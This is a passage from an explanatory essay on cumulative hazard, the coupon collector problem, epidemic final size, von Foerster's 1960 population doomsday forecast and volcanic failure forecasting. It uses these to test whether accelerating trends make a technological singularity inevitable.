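In the third case, the rate is the 10/√(T − t) events per year used earlier, which becomes infinite at T but produces only 100 events on average in the last 25 years before it. If 100 objects share these events at random, each has a cumulative hazard of 1 and again has about a 37% chance of escaping. With exactly 100 events, the chance is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The chance of escape depends on the number of events and not on how fast they come, so the infinite rate at the end makes no difference. *Moments and Deviations* (Motwani and Raghavan,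 1995), a textbook chapter on random processes, includes the general version as an exercise, in which n balls land at random in n bins and about n/e of the bins stay empty, where e is about 2.718.

A rate of 1/(T − t) produces infinitely many events before T, and so does Korzekwa's trend. If each crash in his model involved a car chosen at random from all the cars in the world, every car's cumulative hazard would become infinite by 7 April. But nearly all of that hazard would come in the last second. Before then, only seven more crashes would have happened, and a given car would have had about a 1 in 210 million chance of being in one of them.

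### Objects that are gone in time

An object is exposed to a hazard only while it exists. Suppose a car's hazard of crashing is 1/(T − t) per year at time t, and the car goes on the road 20 years before T. If its owner scraps it s years before T, the cumulative hazard is the natural logarithm of 20/s and the chance of escape is s/20, which falls to zero only if the car stays on the road until T. A car scrapped ten years before T has a 50% chance of never crashing, and one scrapped a year before T has a 5% chance.

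Finite lifetimes matter even more when the hazard is low and steady. A car that has a 1% chance of crashing each year and lasts 15 years has an 86% chance of never crashing. Its replacement starts with a cumulative hazard of zero. The total number of crashes on a street can therefore grow without limit even though most cars never crash.

### When the chances must be independent

The formula has a counterpart for separate occasions, the second Borel-Cantelli lemma. Suppose a car faces an endless series of occasions on which it might crash. According to the lemma, as stated in the probability lecture notes *Sequences of events and their limits*, if the crashes are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, then infinitely many of them happen with probability 1. Universal involvement needs only one crash per car, so the lemma is stronger than necessary. The proof uses the fact that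 1 − p is never more than exp(−p). The chance of escaping a series of independent crashes is therefore at most exp(−S), where S is the sum of their probabilities.

Two series show the difference between an infinite sum and a finite one. If the chances of a crash are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite. The chance of escaping the first three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chance of escaping all those up to 1/1,000 is 1 in 1,000, and the overall chance of escape keeps falling toward zero as more occasions follow. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is about 0.64. The chance of escaping the first three is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, or 62.5%, and the overall chance never falls below 50%, however many occasions follow.

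Independence means that the outcome on one occasion doesn't change the probabilities on the others. Without it, an infinite sum of probabilities doesn't guarantee that the event will ever happen. The lecture notes give the example of a single event counted repeatedly. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a driver moves to Korzekwa's street and then crashes there every year. The chance of a crash is 50% in each future year, so the chances add up to infinity, but half of such drivers never crash there.

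In another of their examples, each car gets a random number between 0 and 1 when it leaves the factory. It crashes on the first occasion if the number is below 1/2, on the second if it is below 1/3, on the third if it is below 1/4, and so on. The crash probabilities are the same as in the first series above, where escape was impossible in the long run. But a car whose number is above 1/2 escapes on every occasion, so half of all cars escape for ever.

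Using the hazard avoids this mistake because it applies only to objects that have escaped so far. A car that gets past the first occasion must have a number above 1/2, so its hazard from then on is zero. The mistake is to add up chances calculated in advance as if each came from a fresh draw. An argument that repeated attempts to build advanced AI must eventually succeed can go wrong in the same way, because all the attempts may fail for the same reason.

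### Reaching every car by random draws

Even if each car is very likely to crash, it may be unlikely that all of them will. At a cumulative hazard of 10, any given car is almost sure to crash, but about 67,000 of the world's 1.47 billion cars would escape.

Mathematicians study the number of draws needed to reach everything as the coupon collector's problem. Each cereal box contains one of n coupons at random, and a collector wants a complete set. For cars, suppose every crash picks one of the n cars at random and there is no limit on the number of crashes a car can survive. When k cars are still untouched, the next crash picks one of them with chance k/n, so it takes n/k crashes on average to reach another. Adding up these waits gives

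n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

For 1.47 billion cars the sum in brackets is about 21.7, the same as the total of the 1/n intervals earlier. Reaching every car therefore takes about 32 billion crashes on average.

| Crashes so far | Average per car | Cars expected to be untouched | Chance that every car has crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 billion | 1 | 541 million | practically 0 |
| 4.41 billion | 3 | 73 million | practically 0 |
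| 14.7 billion | 10 | 67,000 | practically 0 |
| 29.4 billion | 20 | 3 | 5% |
| 31.9 billion | 21.7 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 36.8 billion | 25 | 0.02 | 98% |

The last few cars account for a large share of the crashes needed to involve the whole fleet. About a billion random crashes are enough to involve half the fleet, but the final car alone takes another 1.47 billion on average. If no car could crash more than three times, 4.41 billion crashes would have to involve every car. Without that limit, 4.41 billion crashes leave an average of 73 million cars untouched, because some cars crash four times or more.

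The last column rises from 5% to 98% while the number of crashes grows by only a quarter. Motwani and Raghavan prove that this threshold is sharp. For large n, the chance that n(ln n + c) draws are enough to reach everything approaches exp(−e^−c), where ln is the natural logarithm and c is any fixed number. A forecaster who knew how many random crashes were coming could therefore usually say with confidence whether the crashes would reach the whole fleet. The forecaster would need evidence beyond the trend for both the number of crashes and their randomness.

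### Ross's random urn

The coupon collector has a fixed number of coupons to find, but in Littlewood's urn ten balls go in for each one that comes out, so the number of balls keeps growing. In *Axioms of Probability*, Ross asks what happens if each removal takes a ball at random from those present.

The urn holds 10 balls at the first removal, 19 at the second, 28 at the third and 9n + 1 at the nth. Ball 1 therefore survives the first n removals with probability

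9/10 × 18/19 × 27/28 × ... × 9n/(9n + 1)

Ball 1's chances of removal at successive draws are 1/10, 1/19, 1/28 and so on. These shrink, but their sum is infinite because they are roughly a ninth of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The product of its chances of surviving each draw is therefore zero, so ball 1 comes out before noon with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to a ball that enters later, because an infinite sum stays infinite without its first terms. Ross then adds up all the balls' chances of surviving until noon. Each is zero, so the urn is empty at noon with probability 1.

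The product falls very slowly. Ball 1 has a 57% chance of surviving 100 removals, a 20% chance of surviving a million and a 9% chance of surviving a billion. Every ball is sure to be removed only because the number of removals is infinite. If a minimum interval stopped the process after a billion steps, about nine billion balls would be left in the urn.

Balls can survive infinitely many removals if the population grows fast enough. Suppose 4 balls go in at the first step, 6 at the second, 8 at the third and so on, with one random ball coming out each time. The urn then holds 4, 9, 16 and 25 balls at the first four removals. Ball 1's chances of being removed are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. This is the series above that has a finite sum, and ball 1 has a 50% chance of still being there at noon. Later balls are more likely to survive because the urn is fuller when they arrive. A ball that enters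 at the tenth step has a 10/11 chance.

In this version the urn holds infinitely many balls at noon with probability 1, even though there are as many removals as in Ross's version, at the same times. Each ball's chance of escaping depends on how many others share the risk of removal. The hazard to each object can therefore fall while the rate of events rises, if the number of objects grows faster than the number of events.

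### Cars that never use the street

All these random draws treat every object alike, but cars differ in how often they pass Korzekwa's house. A car that never uses the street has no chance of crashing there, however many other cars do. *you will crash your car in front of my house* ends by asking readers who they think will be driving their car, but most readers' cars will be driven on other streets.

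Averages hide such differences. In each row of the table, the average cumulative hazard is 3.

| How the hazard is distributed | Share that escapes |
|---|---|
| Every car has 3 | 5% |
| Half have 1, half have 5 | 19% |
| Half have 0, half have 6 | 50% |
| 90% have 0, 10% have 30 | 90% |

For a given average hazard, the fewest objects escape when all face the same hazard. The curve exp(−H) flattens as H rises, so adding hazard to cars that are already almost sure to crash barely lowers their chance of escape, while taking the same amount away from cars at lower risk raises theirs much more. An estimate that divides the number of events by the number of objects therefore gives the lowest possible share of escapes, and the true share may be far higher.

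Unequal exposure also distorts trends. Suppose half the cars have a hazard of 10% a year and half have 1%, so the average hazard starts at 5.5%. The high-risk cars tend to crash sooner, so after 20 years most of the cars that have not crashed are low-risk ones, and their average hazard is about 2.3%, even though no car has become safer. A forecaster who assumed that the hazard would stay at 5.5% would expect 33% of cars to go 20 years without a crash, but the true figure is 48%.

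### Why epidemics leave people untouched

Epidemics are a natural test of whether acceleration means that everyone eventually gets involved. Infections accelerate because each infected person can infect several others, who infect others in turn. The key number is the basic reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects when everybody else is still susceptible.

The simplest model assumes that people mix at random, that those who recover are immune and that nobody changes their behaviour. Let z be the share of the population that ever catches the disease. Each of these people makes R infectious contacts on average, spread over the whole population, so everyone receives an average of Rz such contacts. That average is the cumulative hazard, and the share who escape is exp(−Rz). Since the share who escape is also 1 − z,

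1 − z = exp(−Rz)

This is the final-size equation, which goes back to work by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927. For R = 2 the solution is z = 0.797, so about 20% of people never catch the disease. About 6% escape for R = 3, and about 42% for R = 1.5. The share who escape is above zero for every finite R, because each person receives at most R contacts on average.

The table shows an epidemic with R = 2 in a town of 100,000 people, 100 of whom arrive infected. In each round, the people infected in the previous round infect others and then recover.

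| Round | New infections | People never infected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99,900 |
| 1 | 200 | 99,700 |
| 3 | 786 | 98,517 |
| 5 | 2,934 | 94,047 |
| 7 | 9,016 | 79,671 |
| 9 | 15,380 | 51,146 |
| 11 | 8,922 | 28,681 |
| 13 | 2,147 | 21,847 |
| 15 | 381 | 20,547 |
| End | 0 | about 20,300 |

New infections nearly double in each of the first five rounds, but they peak in round 9 and then fall because more and more contacts are with people who are already immune. Once fewer than half the people are susceptible, each case produces less than one new case on average, and the epidemic dies out before it reaches the last 20% of the town. A forecast that extended the early doubling would have had the whole town infected by round 10.

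In the model everyone has the same hazard, so those who escape are lucky, not necessarily more careful or more resistant than the rest. In real populations, people also differ in how many contacts they have, which usually lets more of them escape at the same value of R.

The result applies to a single outbreak. Before vaccination, measles infected nearly every child because births kept supplying susceptible children and the virus kept circulating. A child who escaped one outbreak faced another a few years later, so the cumulative hazard kept rising throughout childhood. Whether an infection reaches nearly everyone therefore depends more on whether it persists than on how sharply it accelerates.

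### Adoption and the people still offline

New products also spread from person to person, but their users usually go on influencing others. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model of this process:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of the market that has adopted the product, p is the strength of outside influences such as advertising, and q is the strength of imitation. The hazard for people who haven't adopted the product yet is p + qF. It is never lower than p, so after t years the cumulative hazard is at least pt. If p is above zero, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and everyone in the market eventually adopts the product.

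With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, for example, adoption is fastest after about six years. About 67% of the market still lacks the product after five years, 19% after ten and 0.4% after twenty. Adoption slows after its peak, as infections do, but only because fewer people are left to adopt.

Outside influence is enough to produce this result, but imitation alone can also do so. If p is zero and a few people already use the product, imitation eventually reaches the whole market, because users in the Bass model never stop influencing others. In the epidemic model, infected people recover and stop passing the disease on. An epidemic with a constant outside source of infection would also eventually reach everyone, as long as they stayed exposed.

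The "market" in this model excludes anyone who would never buy the product, so universal adoption among the people counted is an assumption. A forecaster still has to show that the market includes the whole population.

Internet use offers a check on a very large scale. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online in 2026 and two billion are still offline (ITU, 2026). The revised figure for people online in 2025 was 6.1 billion, or 74%.

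The continued growth looks more like the Bass model than like an epidemic that has burned out. The offline share fell from 26% to 24% in a year, a hazard of about 8% a year. At that pace, the share would take about 20 years to fall to 5%. Rounding alone means the hazard could be anywhere from 4% to 12%, and the wait from 13 to 39 years. The change in the share also reflects births and deaths, so it doesn't give the hazard for any particular person.

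A single hazard would in any case describe everyone poorly. The ITU puts Internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and at 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country but 6.1% in the median least developed country. Coverage explains only a small part of the gap, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. At least a fifth of the world's population could therefore get a signal but doesn't use the Internet, perhaps because of the cost or a lack of skills or interest.

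Places that lag behind may not catch up soon, even when they grow faster. According to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), the number of internet users in the least developed countries was growing by 7.4% a year, more than twice the world rate of 3.3%. But only 34% of people there were online, and the agency didn't expect the gap to close soon.

Even data from the richest countries don't show whether the market includes everybody. Internet use there, at 93%, could still be rising toward 100%, as the Bass model predicts if everyone is in the market, or it could be close to a ceiling. ITU treats Internet use as universal once it reaches 95%, because some people may never want to connect. At that level, about 400 million people worldwide would still be offline.

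## What happened to earlier forecasts of this kind

The best-known singularity calculated from real data was due on Friday 13 November 2026. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, forecast that the human population would approach infinity on that day. The forecast came from a curve fitted to 24 estimates of world population, covering the time of Christ to 1958.

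Biologists at the time usually described populations with the logistic curve, in which growth slows as crowding makes food scarcer. That works for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can talk to one another and cooperate. A larger population can form more effective coalitions against hunger and disease, so each person's contribution to growth rises with the number of people. If N is the population, their model is

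dN/dt = a₀N × N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. This is the earlier equation for hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of 1 + 1/k, so the population becomes infinite at a finite date t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The best fit had these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Since k is almost 1, the population multiplied by the years left before t₀ is nearly constant, so the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. The doubling time was about 33 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that it would fall to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

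"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also considered how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same equation and the evidence of their own day. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper claimed a better position still, because it had to extend two thousand years of data by only 4%. But that 4% contains all the growth from three billion people to infinity. Extending the curve backwards gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper presented this as a bit of fun, but it also shows that a curve can fit two millennia of data well and fail badly outside them.

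### What the authors meant

The exact day was a joke. The margin of error ran from 2021 to 2032. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), *The New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th. It was also his birthday. He had trained as a magician, and the paper is deadpan throughout. Its most famous line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". The historian Alan MacEachern found an early version among von Foerster's papers in which they choke instead. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) describes how von Foerster wrote a withering answer to a letter about the paper, then hurriedly revised it when the editors told him the letter was in jest.

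The warning about population growth was serious. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, published soon after the paper, reported that von Foerster didn't believe people would multiply to infinity and wanted them to control their numbers first. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. The authors thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. Their rejection of the usual fear of famine was also serious. Technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations, and they expected it to do so for at least three more.

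Researchers still disagree about how much of this was a forecast. In October 2026 *Science* published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, who called the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the original paper with him, objected in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall had missed the irony. Rocha says the original paper was meant to show how hopeless it is to extend a fixed model when the system can adapt, which would make the forecast's failure intentional.

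The paper supports Rocha in part. Its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia, and its last section urges people to keep that growth from continuing. But Rocha also says the authors suggested that social or ecological limits would produce a peoplo-stat, whereas the paper says that people should build one and not wait for outside forces. The authors also defended their calculations when mathematicians and demographers attacked them. Birchenall's verdict is about the equation, so it stands regardless of what the authors believed.

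### Thirty years ahead of schedule

The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, but this took about three decades. The table compares the formula with United Nations mid-year estimates.

| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual, in billions | Formula compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 11% too low |
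| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 times too high |

The human population was higher than the equation's forecast until about 1993, midway between the paper's publication in 1960 and the doomsday it predicted for 2026. According to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), the equation did better than most demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and it appeared in textbooks and in a US Supreme Court case on abortion.

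The forecast's failure appeared in the growth rates before it appeared in the totals. In the 1960s the population grew by about 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.6%. In the 1970s it grew by 1.9% against the formula's 2.0%, and in the 1980s by 1.8% against 2.4%. Growth had already fallen behind the formula when Stuart Umpleby, a cyberneticist who followed the forecast for years, published a 1987 letter titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). The title was accurate, since the total was still ahead. A total that starts out ahead can stay ahead for years after its growth rate falls behind, so someone testing a forecast of this kind should compare the rates as well as the totals.

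More data didn't settle the date either. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted three similar curves to figures up to 2000, one with a singularity in 2030, one in 2040 and one in 2050. All three fits were decent, with slightly different exponents.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) re-examined hyperbolic growth using population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist, plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singular date. The line that fits the modern data reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 forecast. But it fits only from about 1700 to 2000, whereas the 1960 paper described growth as following one law for two thousand years. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BC and then gradually accelerated. Around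 1700 its speed quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This supports Birchenall's remark about exceptional circumstances.

Since 2000, population data have departed from the hyperbola. Yakovenko fitted a new curve that follows the hyperbola and then peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations puts the 2026 population already above that peak, at 8.3 billion, and growing by about 0.8% a year, compared with about 0.3% on Yakovenko's curve. The World Bank figures he used are slightly lower, but not by enough to account for the difference. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko argues that a delay of a decade or two would make little difference on the scale of human history. That is true, but a delay of more than fifty years would mean that the symmetrical curve was wrong.

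By the predicted date, the worry about population growth had reversed. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported that many countries were now concerned about low birth rates and shrinking workforces.

### Why the population trend ended

The growth had to slow at some point. One objection in 1960 was that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, which the formula would have required by the spring of 2025. The birth rate sets a tighter limit. At the early-1960s rate of about 35 births per 1,000 people a year, the population would have grown by only 3.5% a year even if nobody had ever died, and the formula predicted faster growth than that from 1999 onwards. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, well below these limits, so something else must have slowed it.

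Demographers attribute the break to the demographic transition. In most countries death rates fall first, as clean water, vaccines and better food keep more children alive. Births stay high for a generation or more, so the population surges. Then births fall too, because parents no longer need many children for a few to survive, schooling makes each child more expensive, more paid work is open to women, and contraception lets couples have only as many children as they want. Women worldwide averaged about five children in the early 1960s and average a little over two now. Nater (2026) says in *Experts*, an article for the advocacy group Population Connection, that two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run.

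The surge and the later slowdown were therefore part of the same process. Falling death rates speed up growth only until they are low, and von Foerster's data stopped when the surge was strongest. His equation combined births and deaths into a single growth rate, so it couldn't show that the acceleration from falling death rates was running out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the equation also didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

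In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age, wrote to von Foerster after reading about his paper in *Time*. She argued that overpopulation would soon be regulated if women could have only the children they wanted. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the world has made the cut that von Foerster's paper asked for. Some governments used coercion, most notoriously China's, but births also fell steeply in countries such as Brazil that had no such policy.

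A second explanation looks at the feedback loop behind the hyperbola. It has two links: more people produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people. Suppose each person adds the same small percentage to technology, A, each year:

dA/dt = gNA

where g is a constant. For most of history, extra food led to extra people instead of higher incomes, so N rose in proportion to A. Replacing A with N gives dN/dt = gN², which is von Foerster's hyperbola almost exactly. Now suppose that better technology stops producing more people. N is then constant, gN is just a number, and the same equation makes technology grow exponentially. The singularity disappears even though people are as inventive as before.

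The economist Michael Kremer found evidence for the loop in 1993. For most of history, world population growth had risen roughly in proportion to population. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated about 12,000 years ago. Eurasia and Africa together started with the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. When European sailors reconnected them, the regions ranked in the same order by population density and level of technology. There are few such regions and they differ in many other ways, but the loop would produce this pattern.

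The second link broke when incomes began to rise faster than families grew, which happened in parts of Europe in the nineteenth century and in most of the world in the twentieth. This timing fits the growth of world output, which averaged about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, the fastest sustained pace on record, and has been slower since. However, the number of researchers has increased much faster than the population since 1960, and by the equation above this should have sped up technical progress even without a population boom. It didn't, so each researcher now seems to add a smaller percentage to technology than before, and the first link has weakened as well.

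The two explanations are compatible. Demographers explain why births fell, and the loop explains why that fall stopped population growth from accelerating, as well as leaving fewer people. In both explanations, the exponent that von Foerster treated as a constant of human nature depended on how families responded to better conditions, and that response changed.

### Rock that is about to break

In one field, specialists extend a rising rate to infinity and sometimes get the date right. Before a volcano erupts or a slope collapses, small earthquakes or ground movements often speed up. In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a way to use this in the journal *Nature*, drawing on experiments with artificial slopes by the Japanese engineer Teruki Fukuzono. If R is the rate of earthquakes or movement, then

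dR/dt = AR^α

where A and α are constants. It is again the equation for hyperbolic growth, now applied to a rate. Observed values of α are often close to 2, and in that case one divided by the rate falls in a straight line. The forecaster draws the line, extends it to zero and reads off the date. Specialists call this the failure forecast method.

Suppose a slope moves 10 millimetres a day on day 0, 12.5 on day 2, 16.7 on day 4 and 25 on day 6. The inverses of these speeds are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 days per millimetre. They fall by 0.02 every two days, so a straight line through them reaches zero on day 10. Korzekwa's graph of shrinking intervals works the same way, so he in effect applied the failure forecast method to a street.

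The difference is what causes the acceleration. Rock under load develops small cracks. Each crack shifts weight onto the rock still intact, which then cracks faster, until the cracks join up and the rock gives way. Researchers can watch this in a laboratory by squeezing a sample until it breaks. The slope falls or the magma escapes before the rate becomes infinite, but the date at which the formula predicts an infinite rate is a good guess at when that will happen.

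### Errors in the straight line

Nobody formally tested how well the method worked for more than twenty years, until Andrew Bell and colleagues did so in 2011 using simulated data, laboratory samples and records from volcanoes. They found that fitting a straight line to inverse rates gives biased and imprecise forecasts, because ordinary line fitting assumes a kind of error that earthquake counts don't have.

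Random variation in daily earthquake counts biases the average of their inverses. If earthquakes come at random at an average of four a day, some days will have two and some six. The inverse of the average is 0.25, but the average of the daily inverses is about 0.33, because quiet days raise it more than busy days lower it. At an average of one a day, the error goes the other way. Days without earthquakes have no inverse, so the forecaster has to leave them out, and the average comes to 0.77 instead of 1. The line can therefore tilt in either direction, depending on how active the volcano is. When Bell and colleagues fitted the curve to the counts themselves and treated the errors as random variation in counts, their forecasts converged on the true failure time more accurately.

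In 2013 Bell and two of the same colleagues used simulations to test how good such forecasts could be in the best case, when the earthquakes really do follow the curve. Even then, the forecast date becomes precise only when there is little time left to use it. Suppose the rate is c/(T − t) earthquakes a day, where T is the date of the eruption, and the forecaster knows c exactly. The standard error of the forecast is then at best about √(2/c) times the time remaining. With c = 50, that is two days when the eruption is ten days off and about five hours when it is one day off. With c = 8, it is half the time remaining. Real forecasters must also estimate c and the exponent, so they do worse.

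### Hits and false alarms

Most published successes are retrospective. A researcher takes a past eruption and finds that the line fitted to the earthquakes before it would have predicted the right day. This leaves out accelerations that died away without an eruption, and it often uses data from the last hours, which nobody would have had in time for a useful forecast.

Some tests avoid the second fault. In 2015 Axel Boué and colleagues applied a version of the method to explosions at the Colima volcano in Mexico, using only the data available at each moment. When the earthquakes had sped up in a single phase, the forecasts became accurate and reliable after about 80% of the sequence. When they had sped up, slowed and sped up again, forecasting was harder. In 2018 Bell and colleagues studied an explosion at Tungurahua in Ecuador. Earthquakes had followed the expected curve for more than a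 day beforehand, and the forecast, again made in hindsight, matched the actual start within its margin of error. But the earthquakes all came from one source that kept slipping under a growing load, not from cracks spreading through the rock. Different physical processes can produce the same curve, so a good fit doesn't confirm the mechanism.

The method had a mixed record at Veslemannen, an unstable slope in western Norway that Lene Kristensen and colleagues described in 2021. During five years of monitoring, the slope repeatedly sped up after rain. The authorities declared the highest level of danger and evacuated people 16 times, relying mainly on fixed speed thresholds to decide when people should leave. Usually the slope slowed down again. Extrapolating the inverse speed was of little use in most of these episodes, but it did help to forecast the final collapse in September 2019. An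 alarm that is usually false can still be worth having if evacuation means a few days away from home and staying could be fatal.

Forecasters do best when they have seen the same thing happen many times. After the great eruption of Mount St. Helens in May 1980, its lava dome grew through a series of smaller eruptions. Donald Swanson and colleagues reported that scientists had predicted 13 eruptions between June 1980 and the end of 1982, the last seven between three days and three weeks ahead. The scientists used earthquake records, measurements of ground movement and, to a lesser extent, gas measurements, and they learned from each eruption what to look for before the next.

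Nobody could practise on the world's population in this way. Von Foerster had 24 data points, but they all came from one history, and he had no earlier case of a planet's population following the curve to its end. He did have a reasonable mechanism, so having one isn't enough to make a forecast reliable. Parents, unlike cracked rock under load, could decide to respond differently by having fewer children. But the slope at Veslemannen also changed course each time rain started or stopped, so a forecaster there had to keep measuring and redraw the line.

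The two forecasts also depend on different conditions. A slope has to fail only once, and it can do so without any quantity becoming infinite or even very large, so the formula can be wrong about the last hour and still give the right day. The population forecast needed the curve to hold through numbers of people that no planet could contain. Korzekwa's forecast needs more than that, because every car must also crash, and correctly predicting the date when one slope fails gives no reason to think that every other slope will fail.

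## Testing the claim that a technological singularity is inevitable

Korzekwa concludes that every car will crash by counting crashes and reasoning that there will be too many for any car to avoid. None of the best-known arguments for a technological singularity includes this counting step. Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers all use something like his first step, a process that keeps speeding up, but they conclude that it will produce machines far more capable than people. The faults in the counting step therefore don't affect their arguments, and a very capable machine doesn't require an infinite rate of anything.

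*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, separates the "Explosion thesis" from the "Inevitability thesis". Someone can believe that a machine able to improve itself would soon far surpass people and still doubt that anybody will build one.

### How strong the claims are

Good wrote that, given an ultraintelligent machine, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" applies only to what would follow from such a machine. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, and nobody did. A line in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also suggests that he didn't think the machine would come regardless of what people did: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He would have had little reason to urge early construction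 if he thought people couldn't affect when the machine arrived.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he called it "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". This claim depends on the Singularity being possible. He allowed that the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, in which case "we might never see a Singularity". Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex machines. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but the cause was heat, and chips that do many calculations in parallel kept computing power rising. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not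 yet ended. He remained open to the possibility that he was wrong, and *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his work, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that only "a worldwide totalitarian system that relinquishes the very idea of progress" could stop the acceleration, and that even this would probably fail to avert the dangers, because research would go underground. His main evidence is that computing power grew smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. This is good evidence that the trend can survive unintended disruptions, but weak evidence that it could survive a deliberate effort to stop it, because no government tried to stop computers from getting faster during that period.

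Chalmers (2010) sets out the reasoning most carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Every premise includes the qualifier "absent defeaters", and so does the conclusion: "There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters)."

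The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. In an essay on the website of the think tank IEET, he complained that Chalmers wouldn't define his terms and that "absent defeaters" meant absent anything that might get in the way. The paper answers both complaints by defining its terms and counting as a defeater only something that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. If the ability itself runs out because each improvement is harder than the last, a premise is false and the argument fails. The conclusion therefore has content, but it doesn't claim that a singularity is inevitable. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are "motivational", meaning that people or machines choose not to go on, or stop others from doing so.

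Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ is a feedback loop with a finite number of rounds. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. This depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also describes how the thesis might fail, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on. Compounded, those gains level off about 21% above the starting point.

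### One event that reaches everyone

In the parody, each crash involves one car, so reaching every car takes at least as many crashes as there are cars. But one event is enough if it involves every object at once. The asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago changed the climate everywhere, and it didn't come at the end of a series of ever more frequent asteroids. An AI system able to reshape the world would also reach everyone at once.

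Korzekwa's parody therefore doesn't refute a singularity of this kind. By the same reasoning, shrinking intervals don't support it, because a long run of events that each affect a few people gives no reason to expect one that affects everybody. Supporting it would take evidence about how many people a single event can affect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers within hours. Few single events in computing have affected so many machines, yet Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all machines running Windows.

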